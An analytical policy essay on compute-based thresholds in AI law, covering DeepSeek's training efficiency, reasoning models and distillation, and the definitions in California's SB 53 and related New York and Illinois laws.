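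Better methods also make a fixed compute threshold laxer over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates suggesting that improved methods have had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Banking has no close counterpart, since a bank with $50 billion can't use a new technique to acquire the deposits of a $500 billion bank.

A bank's size is also more directly related to harm, because it limits how much depositors and lenders can lose, whereas the number of operations used to train a model does not limit the damage the model can do. Banks fail often enough for regulators to learn from past failures, but the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent have not happened.

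Bank supervisors can watch a company approach a size threshold over several quarters and phase in its new duties. The phase-in worked badly for Silicon Valley Bank, which passed $100 billion in assets in 2021 and would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. In AI, a phase-in that long could outlast the model's commercial life. But a developer decides how much compute to use before it starts training, so it needs a long transition less than a bank that grows when its customers deposit more money.

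Bank supervisors also had far more staff. The Federal Reserve assigned about 20 people to Silicon Valley Bank once it passed $100 billion in assets, while the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people to cover all the general-purpose models on the market. If 20 people with ready access to one bank acted too slowly, an AI regulator with far fewer people per company will probably find it harder to rely on judgement.

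### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to frontier AI, using "principle" for what other lawyers call a standard. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. The chapter is mainly about what developers must do rather than which developers the law covers. Leonie Koessler, who wrote the defence of compute thresholds with Heim, also co-wrote this chapter.

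Rules offer more certainty than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage developers to comply superficially. Principles adapt better and suit cases where a regulator doesn't yet know what conduct would best reduce the risk. Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a spectrum, so some requirements can be more specific than others, and each can change over time. They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. As knowledge improves, the law should probably rely more on rules.

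This advice depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

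Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who doubts these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start. The last assumption depends on where the compute threshold sits. Google can afford lawyers to work out what "safe and secure" requires, but as compute gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold and find the uncertainty harder to bear. If lawmakers don't update the threshold, the case for writing the duties as principles also weakens.

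The proposal assumes that regulators have limited expertise. This is a good reason not to have them write detailed instructions, but it is also a problem for the proposal, because applying principles requires a regulator who can tell whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The advice to build up expertise is therefore urgent. Without that expertise, a principle leaves most decisions to the developers, whose incentives Schuett and colleagues don't trust.

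### Presumptions and discretion

Lawmakers can also mix rules and standards within the test for which models the law covers. The EU's presumption is a rule that a developer can challenge, and the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold adds a standard. Schauer illustrates the difference between these two corrections with a restaurant that bans dogs. The restaurant narrows its rule if it admits a guide dog, and extends it if it also turns away bears and pigs, which the sign didn't mention. He says that extending a rule seems to involve a greater use of authority, but warns that this impression depends on whether one thinks officials do more harm by wrongly using their power or by wrongly failing to use it.

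For AI, what happens when nobody acts may matter more. Under the EU's Act, until officials intervene, a model above the threshold keeps its extra duties and a dangerous model below it has none of them. Similarly, the American banking law of 2018 exempted banks below $250 billion from the stricter standards unless the Federal Reserve decided otherwise. A legislature that worries more about missed dangers than about needless paperwork should therefore set a lower threshold and let developers argue for exemptions, as long as officials answer them quickly.

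A legislature can also make the number quicker to revise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and collect public comments afterwards. It also cites a survey that found American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline, such as a review due every few years. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets no such deadline.

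## DeepSeek and reasoning models: high capability from less training compute

How often a compute threshold needs revising depends largely on how quickly developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Hooker's examples from 2024 give little evidence of this speed because they compared models by parameters, not operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon provided better evidence. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and a month later DeepSeek-R1, which builds on V3 and reasons at length before answering. Both performed about as well as leading American models, and DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to work out its training compute.

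### How much compute DeepSeek used

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly put the total at about 6 × 10^25, well over the European threshold. Fine-tuning hardly changes the total, since it took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

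DeepSeek put the cost of those chip-hours at $5.6 million, assuming $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Some commentators doubted the figure, but Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* argues that the number of chip-hours is, if anything, high for a model of this design. Even at ten times that cost, V3 would have met neither condition in SB 1047.

Part of DeepSeek's saving came from making operations cheaper rather than from using fewer of them. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones.

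In early 2025, V3's scores were close to the best available. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek described it as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though worse than both at recalling facts in English. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, agrees and places V3 ahead of Llama 3.1, whose largest version took more than eleven times as many operations to train. The survey also rates R1 as on par with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

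DeepSeek's results support the complaint that the European threshold misses capable models. V3 used well under 10^25 FLOP of training compute and outperformed a model that used nearly four times the threshold. The results don't support the same complaint about the American threshold, because the models that V3 and R1 matched were probably below 10^26 FLOP as well.

Newer models have long since passed those scores. But open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as V3 and R1, are still not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its index of general capability. The gap looks wider on tests with secret questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on those tests, compared with four to six on public ones. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open model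 of October 2026, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. A British government institute had estimated four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The leading open models have also grown. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is more than four times as many as V3. The parameter count doesn't reveal K3's training compute, but it suggests that open developers are not relying on efficiency alone.

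### How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Developers can make a model more capable without more training compute by improving their methods and data, letting the model compute for longer when it answers, or training it on the outputs of a stronger model.

Researchers have spent the most effort on measuring how better methods and data improve algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold improvement per year. Later estimates tend to be higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up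 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure still.

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. It combines four earlier estimates. But it mainly reflects the compute a model needs to answer questions, while a training threshold depends on the compute needed to train it.

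| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 28 months (15 to 48) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 15 to 40 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 months |
| Tadepalli, mainly for answering | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 30 months (14 to 66) |

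The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute, and because models outgrow most tests too quickly for those tests to measure a long trend. An unusual pair of models can then distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, used roughly a fifth of the compute and performed about as well. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly, finds rates from twofold to 400-fold, and describes the method as quite unreliable.

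DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 came out 21 months later and used about a sixth as many, which corresponds to a halving every eight months. Since V3 was also the better model, the compute needed to match GPT-4 had presumably fallen further.

For a legislature, the important quantity is how long a fixed threshold lasts. If the compute needed for some ability starts at *C* and halves every *T* months, then after *t* months:

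compute needed = *C* × 2^(−*t*/*T*)

A tenfold fall in the training compute needed for a given capability takes about 3.32 halving times, which is about 27 months if the halving time is 8 months and about 53 months if it is 16.

If a dangerous ability took exactly 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023, it would take about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026 at the faster of those two rates, which is below even the European threshold. At the slower rate it would take about 2 × 10^25, so the European law would still cover a model with that ability, but an American law based on 10^26 would not. A threshold meant to last ten years would fail at either rate.

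### Reasoning models and the compute they use to answer

OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes additional inference compute, the operations a model uses to respond to a prompt rather than during training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how a developer can train a model to do this. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from V3 before any fine-tuning and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The training program then compared each attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

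advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the model to make attempts like the correct ones more likely, and then moves on to new problems. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for laying out its answers properly.)

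The model's answers grew longer as training went on, because longer reasoning more often led to a correct result. DeepSeek hadn't told it to reason at length. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It scored 86.7% when DeepSeek had it answer each question several times and took the most common answer.

The increase to 77.9% came from both extra training and longer answers. A compute threshold can count the extra training, but that training uses little compute for the improvement it brings. Before late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a model match one with roughly ten times its pre-training compute. Epoch says this figure is rough and varies between tests.

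The further rise to 86.7% came entirely from inference compute, which a training threshold doesn't count. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a 10,000-token answer from R1 takes about 7 × 10^14 operations, less than a four-billionth of V3's training compute. A user could ask for a hundred such answers and keep the best, and the total would still be far below any threshold that regulators use.

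Ord warned of this possibility, but the AIME result also suggests a limit. Repeating the question added about 9 percentage points, whereas the new training and longer answers added 62. A regulator who tested R1-Zero with generous inference compute would have learned most of what users could get from it, but its training compute alone would have given the regulator little reason to run that test.

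Reasoning models have also sped up progress. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6.

### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also save compute through distillation. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares the results:

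| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 got the same GPQA score as V3 had a few weeks earlier. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that is roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, or a four-thousandth of V3's training compute. This doesn't include the compute Alibaba had already used to train the underlying Qwen model.

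None of these totals includes the compute used to train R1 itself, which the European guidelines would also leave out. A law that tried to count it would be hard to apply whenever the stronger model belonged to a competitor. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained as much as 100 billion tokens that way.

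Epoch found that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a good score on one mathematics test by several orders of magnitude, but estimates that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold and probably less than tenfold. Smaller models lose more of the original's ability, as the table shows, and some do well on the tests their developers aimed at but worse on others. A model distilled from R1 also mostly acquires abilities R1 already has, so distillation is more useful for spreading existing abilities than for producing new ones.

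### Compute as a cost that developers try to cut

In the spring of 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball argued that developers would keep finding such savings. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he contrasts AI with banking. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to accept the stricter rules that come with size. AI developers see compute as a cost and would rather get the same result with less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to economise. Start-ups and universities can't afford much compute, and American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Even OpenAI and Google can save millions of dollars through a small gain in efficiency.

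Ball thought this left lawmakers with two bad options:

- They could raise the threshold as the largest models grew. The law would then cover only a few big companies, which he thought already took safety seriously, while smaller developers soon reached the same abilities outside it.
- They could leave the threshold at 10^26. The law would eventually cover much of the industry, at great expense and with little evidence so far that advanced AI had caused harm.

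He was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest models but otherwise wanted governments to adapt existing laws and develop voluntary testing standards.

Ball was right that developers try to reduce the compute needed for a given result. But they have mostly used these efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to use less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. AI companies have thus behaved much like the banks in his comparison. A developer that wants to lead the field still has strong reasons to cross a threshold, even if its competitors can later match the result while staying below it.

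That autumn, Ball added in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that SB 1047 would probably not have covered the first versions of o1, although Wiener wrote the bill for the next generation of leading models. He also raised an enforcement problem. If developers learn to train one model across several data centres, they can hide the size of the training run from any single cloud company. A customer who splits 10^26 operations equally among four companies uses 2.5 × 10^25 at each, so none of the four would report that the customer had crossed the threshold.

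Splitting a training run doesn't change the developer's total compute, so an honest company would still have the same duties. It does weaken Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check the figure, unless a regulator can combine the cloud companies' records. Ball didn't expect OpenAI or its main rivals to hide their training runs, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would train a leading model on millions of home computers. But OpenAI soon split a run in a less extreme way. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that it had to train GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because no single one was big enough.

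### Whether new abilities still appear first in the largest models

Heim had helped develop a reply before Ball published his posts. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" lets every developer, including the richest, get more from the compute it already has. If everybody can use the same improvements, the company with the most compute stays ahead and finds new abilities first, and others acquire them later.

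The length of the delay depends on how fast training compute and efficiency grow. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's training compute and uses the same methods. If both increase their compute fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the follower reaches each of the leader's abilities about ten months later. At Epoch's faster estimate of efficiency progress, the delay falls to about seven months, but the leader still reaches each ability first.

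The record since 2023 closely matches this calculation. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. R1 is at the short end of that range, since DeepSeek released it about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. The close match may be partly luck, because distillation shortens the delay and nobody knows the exact ratio of compute between the two countries.

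Efficiency gains may even favour the companies with the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew from about sixfold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at larger scales, the companies with the most compute gain the most from some new methods. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, one hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

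GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with a compute threshold. Epoch thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by extending the reasoning training of a smaller model than by pre-training a larger one. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of compute growth, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

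GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, or less than about 6 × 10^25 operations. A law based on 10^26 would not have covered most of the leading models of that period, while the European threshold would have covered any that used at least half as much compute as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of these models without clearly outperforming them.

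This is consistent with Pilz and colleagues, who wrote about companies that invest heavily in compute, not about the largest individual training runs. OpenAI remained such a company. Epoch estimates that its spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. But the laws discussed so far count the operations used to train each model, so they would treat GPT-4.5 as more worrying than GPT-5, which is backwards if the concern is capability.

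Epoch expected this to be temporary. Developers had found a way to improve their models with little compute, but they were expanding it so quickly that it would soon take up a large part of their training budgets. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but no public estimate of its training compute had appeared by early December, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

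New abilities may keep appearing first in the largest models. That would be a reason to examine those models early, but examining them would not control an ability once others could reproduce it. Some harms depend on what a model can do in absolute terms. A model that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen doesn't become safer because a better one exists. Pilz and colleagues accept this and warn that in fields such as biotechnology, a better model may not provide a defence against a weaker one. They want governments to use the time before others catch up to prepare, for instance by having the leading companies share what they learn about new dangers.

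That delay is short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

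## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: adding company revenue to the compute line

California's legislators kept the threshold of 10^26 operations when they tried again after the veto of SB 1047, even though DeepSeek had by then matched leading American models with about a thirtieth of that compute. They made the duties much lighter and added a second test, the developer's annual revenue, to decide which developers have the heavier of them. Governor Newsom signed the new law, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that use the same definition of a frontier model.

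### Who the California law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a drug-design tool such as MegaSyn falls outside the law however much compute its training uses.

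A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Training compute | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations or less | No duties | No duties |
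| More than 10^26 operations | Publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, and also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from internal use |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on its use. They would fit on a page, and a developer can put them in the technical document it already publishes with a model.

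The safety framework takes more work. The company has to explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about that risk, how it protects the model's weights, and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company chooses its own tests and limits. The law doesn't prescribe any particular standard for these disclosures, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

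SB 53 therefore has a kind of second stage, but the developer runs it. No official decides whether an individual model is dangerous, and the developer of a harmless model can't apply for an exemption as it can in Europe. The best defence of the law's over-inclusion, as with Biden's order, is that wrongly covering a harmless model puts little burden on its developer. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the committee describes it as a penalty for large frontier developers, so a smaller company that failed to publish its page of facts would apparently not face it.

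### What the revenue test can and cannot fix

In an earlier analysis, the Assembly committee proposed a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents.

Adding a revenue test deals fairly well with harmless models from small companies. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a harmless model with 2 × 10^26 operations. By Clark's method, the training would have cost about $200 million in 2024, and perhaps half as much by late 2026, so a company with generous investors could afford it. Under SB 53, the start-up has only the lighter duties.

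A revenue condition also stays effective longer than SB 1047's training-cost condition, which would have exempted larger models each year as computing got cheaper. Google would still meet a revenue condition however little it paid for a training run.

But a company has to meet both tests before the heavier duties apply, so adding a revenue test can only reduce the number of companies that have them. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 30 were above the compute threshold and 8 of those were dangerous. If small companies made 12 of the 30, including one of the dangerous ones, the heavier duties would cover 18 models, 7 of them dangerous. The share of covered models that are dangerous would rise from 27% to 39%, while the share of all dangerous models covered would fall from 80% to 70%. The law would still not apply at all to the 2 dangerous models below the compute threshold.

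Three trade groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that the revenue test left out small companies with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as their example. Newsom's own expert group had also warned that thresholds based on a company's characteristics might miss such developers. But DeepSeek is a poor example, because its V3 model took too few operations to train to meet SB 53's compute threshold, so the law would not have covered it even without the revenue test.

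The committee's analysis lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of modern frontier models. By Epoch's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they probably didn't count as frontier models under the bill's compute threshold. Epoch's list of large models gives no figure for o3 or Gemini 2.0.

In a finding at the start of SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need another law. Legislating in stages is defensible, but it leaves the risks from capable small models to be addressed later.

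Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. AI start-ups pay for training mostly with investors' money. A company with $2 billion in the bank but nothing yet on sale would count as small. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that a developer's affiliates might include major investors. The statute defines affiliates by control, so a parent company's revenue counts but the revenue of an investor with a small stake normally doesn't. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in February keeps the lighter duties until the following January.

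The expert group also worried about the opposite mistake, where a revenue threshold covers a big non-AI company that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids this, since it would cover a supermarket chain, for example, only if the chain also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### New York, Illinois and a federal draft

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Maldonado notes that it also covered distilled models.

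Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition, drops the cost condition and no longer covers distilled models. Like California, New York puts its most significant obligations on large frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.

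The two deletions work in opposite directions. Without the cost condition, the law covers more models as computing gets cheaper.

Dropping distilled models narrows the law and is probably the more serious change. DeepSeek's distilled models needed so little extra training that no threshold near 10^26 operations will cover models like them, so lawmakers who want to cover them have to mention distillation. New York's original bill mentioned it, unlike California's law.

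Illinois has enacted SB 315, which according to Maldonado uses the same definition. So does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft that would add a federal definition. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A shared definition is practical for developers, who can count a model's training operations once and know whether it meets the definition in all three states. But the agreement is little evidence that 10^26 is the right number. New York and Illinois followed California, California kept the figure from SB 1047, and SB 1047 used the same figure as Biden's order, which never explained it. The other two states' definitions will also miss any dangerous model that California's misses.

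### Whose compute counts?

SB 53 counts compute in two definitions, which are worded differently. The test for a frontier model adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The test for a frontier developer counts the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. The two totals are the same if one company does all the training, but they can differ when one company builds on another's open model.

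Suppose company A trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Company B downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The result appears to be a frontier model, since California's definition counts the original training run without saying who must have carried it out. But neither company crossed the threshold on its own, so on the plain wording neither is a frontier developer, and no one would have a duty to report on a frontier model available in California.

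| Original training | Later training | Total | Who has duties under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 by A | 2 × 10^25 by A | 1.1 × 10^26 | A |
| 9 × 10^25 by A | 2 × 10^25 by B | 1.1 × 10^26 | Apparently nobody |
| 9 × 10^25 by A | 1.1 × 10^26 by B | 2 × 10^26 | B |
| 2 × 10^26 by A | 10^24 by B | 2.01 × 10^26 | A, but apparently not B |

The first two rows could describe identical models, with the same abilities and total compute. This is a better example of arbitrariness than the choice between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, because the outcome depends on how two companies divided the work.

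A regulator might argue that B "used" all the compute in A's model by building on it. This reading would close the gap, but it would also make anyone who briefly fine-tuned a large open model a frontier developer. Andreessen Horowitz feared SB 1047 would do this. That result would be hard to reconcile with a law meant to spare small companies.

In the last row, B might remove the safety training from A's model with far less than 10^24 operations and then release the result. The trade groups asked legislators to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the enacted definitions don't address this. A has to publish facts about models that it releases itself, so B's release probably creates no new publishing duty for A. It is less clear whether B's version still counts as one of A's frontier models if something goes wrong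 with it.

Under SB 53, a company that modifies somebody else's model counts as a developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own. Other drafters chose lower limits. The European guidelines set the limit at a third of the compute used to train the original model, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations if the original took 2 × 10^26. SB 1047 set it at 3 × 10^25 operations and also required the modification to cost at least $10 million.

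The gap in the second row was mostly theoretical when Newsom signed the law. A developer starting from the largest Llama 3.1 model would have needed another 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26, costing about $65 million by Clark's method. The gap should matter more as open models grow and as developers use more compute for reasoning training, which a second company can add to a model it has downloaded. A legislature could close it by stating whose operations count and setting a lower threshold for later training, as the Commission did.

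### How many models are above the line

Maldonado bases her complaint about over-inclusion on the projections that Epoch AI published in May 2025, three months after Grok-3 passed 10^26.

Epoch first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on computing clusters, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the run. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then compared the training compute of past models with the largest run of their time, and assumed future models would follow a similar distribution. Finally, it estimated how many notable models developers would release each year, drew that many from the projected distribution, and counted those above 10^26.

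The results depend heavily on how much companies invest and on how many of them stay close to the leader. Epoch varied these, along with the total number of models:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
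| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning ran a similar simulation on the same Epoch database and projected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. The two forecasts are broadly compatible, but they aren't really independent because they use the same data.

The forecasts may also undercount the models a law would cover. Epoch included only publicly known models that met its notability criteria, and it counted each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model and also for a substantially modified version of an existing one.

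The number of publicly identified models above 10^26 is so far well below the median projection of about 10 by 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model may be below the threshold. In July 2026, Epoch gave the largest known training run as Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. That makes two or three publicly identified models above the threshold, and no fuller count had appeared by early December.

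One explanation is that very large runs became less common than Epoch expected. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 by July 2026, eight times the figure for Grok 4. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Transformer reports that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some people think this is because it lacked the other companies' improvements in method. That result gave developers less reason to spend money on one enormous run.

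The other explanation is that the models exist but outsiders can't count them. Epoch's list has no compute estimate for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others because their developers published too little. The leading models of late 2026 may well be above 10^26. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation matters more, so it neither confirms nor refutes the forecast of 30 models by January 2027.

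Even if the forecast is right, the 200 models may come from fewer than 200 regulated companies. A large frontier developer writes one safety framework for all its frontier models and adds a transparency report for each further model. Maldonado describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax of risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties. California legislators removed the audits before passing the bill, and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to write a framework. The number of models above the line is a much better argument against the European rules, which require testing and security measures for each model with systemic risk.

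### California's yearly review

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly committee. The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the Legislature, which alone can act on them.

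The department has to consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, whether "frontier developer" still describes companies at the frontier, and whether "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced ones. The California Department of Technology lists what the statute tells it to take into account:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, with a preference for matching a federal definition if that is consistent with the law's purposes
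- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, preferably before training starts
- how simple it is to tell
- whether somebody other than the developer can check

The list doesn't include how well a definition picks out dangerous models. The last three considerations are about convenience and enforcement, and they favour training compute for the same reasons Heim and Koessler gave. The committee thought the department could still recommend criteria based on capabilities, and the statute doesn't forbid it. But a department that gave these considerations much weight would probably propose a different number of operations instead.

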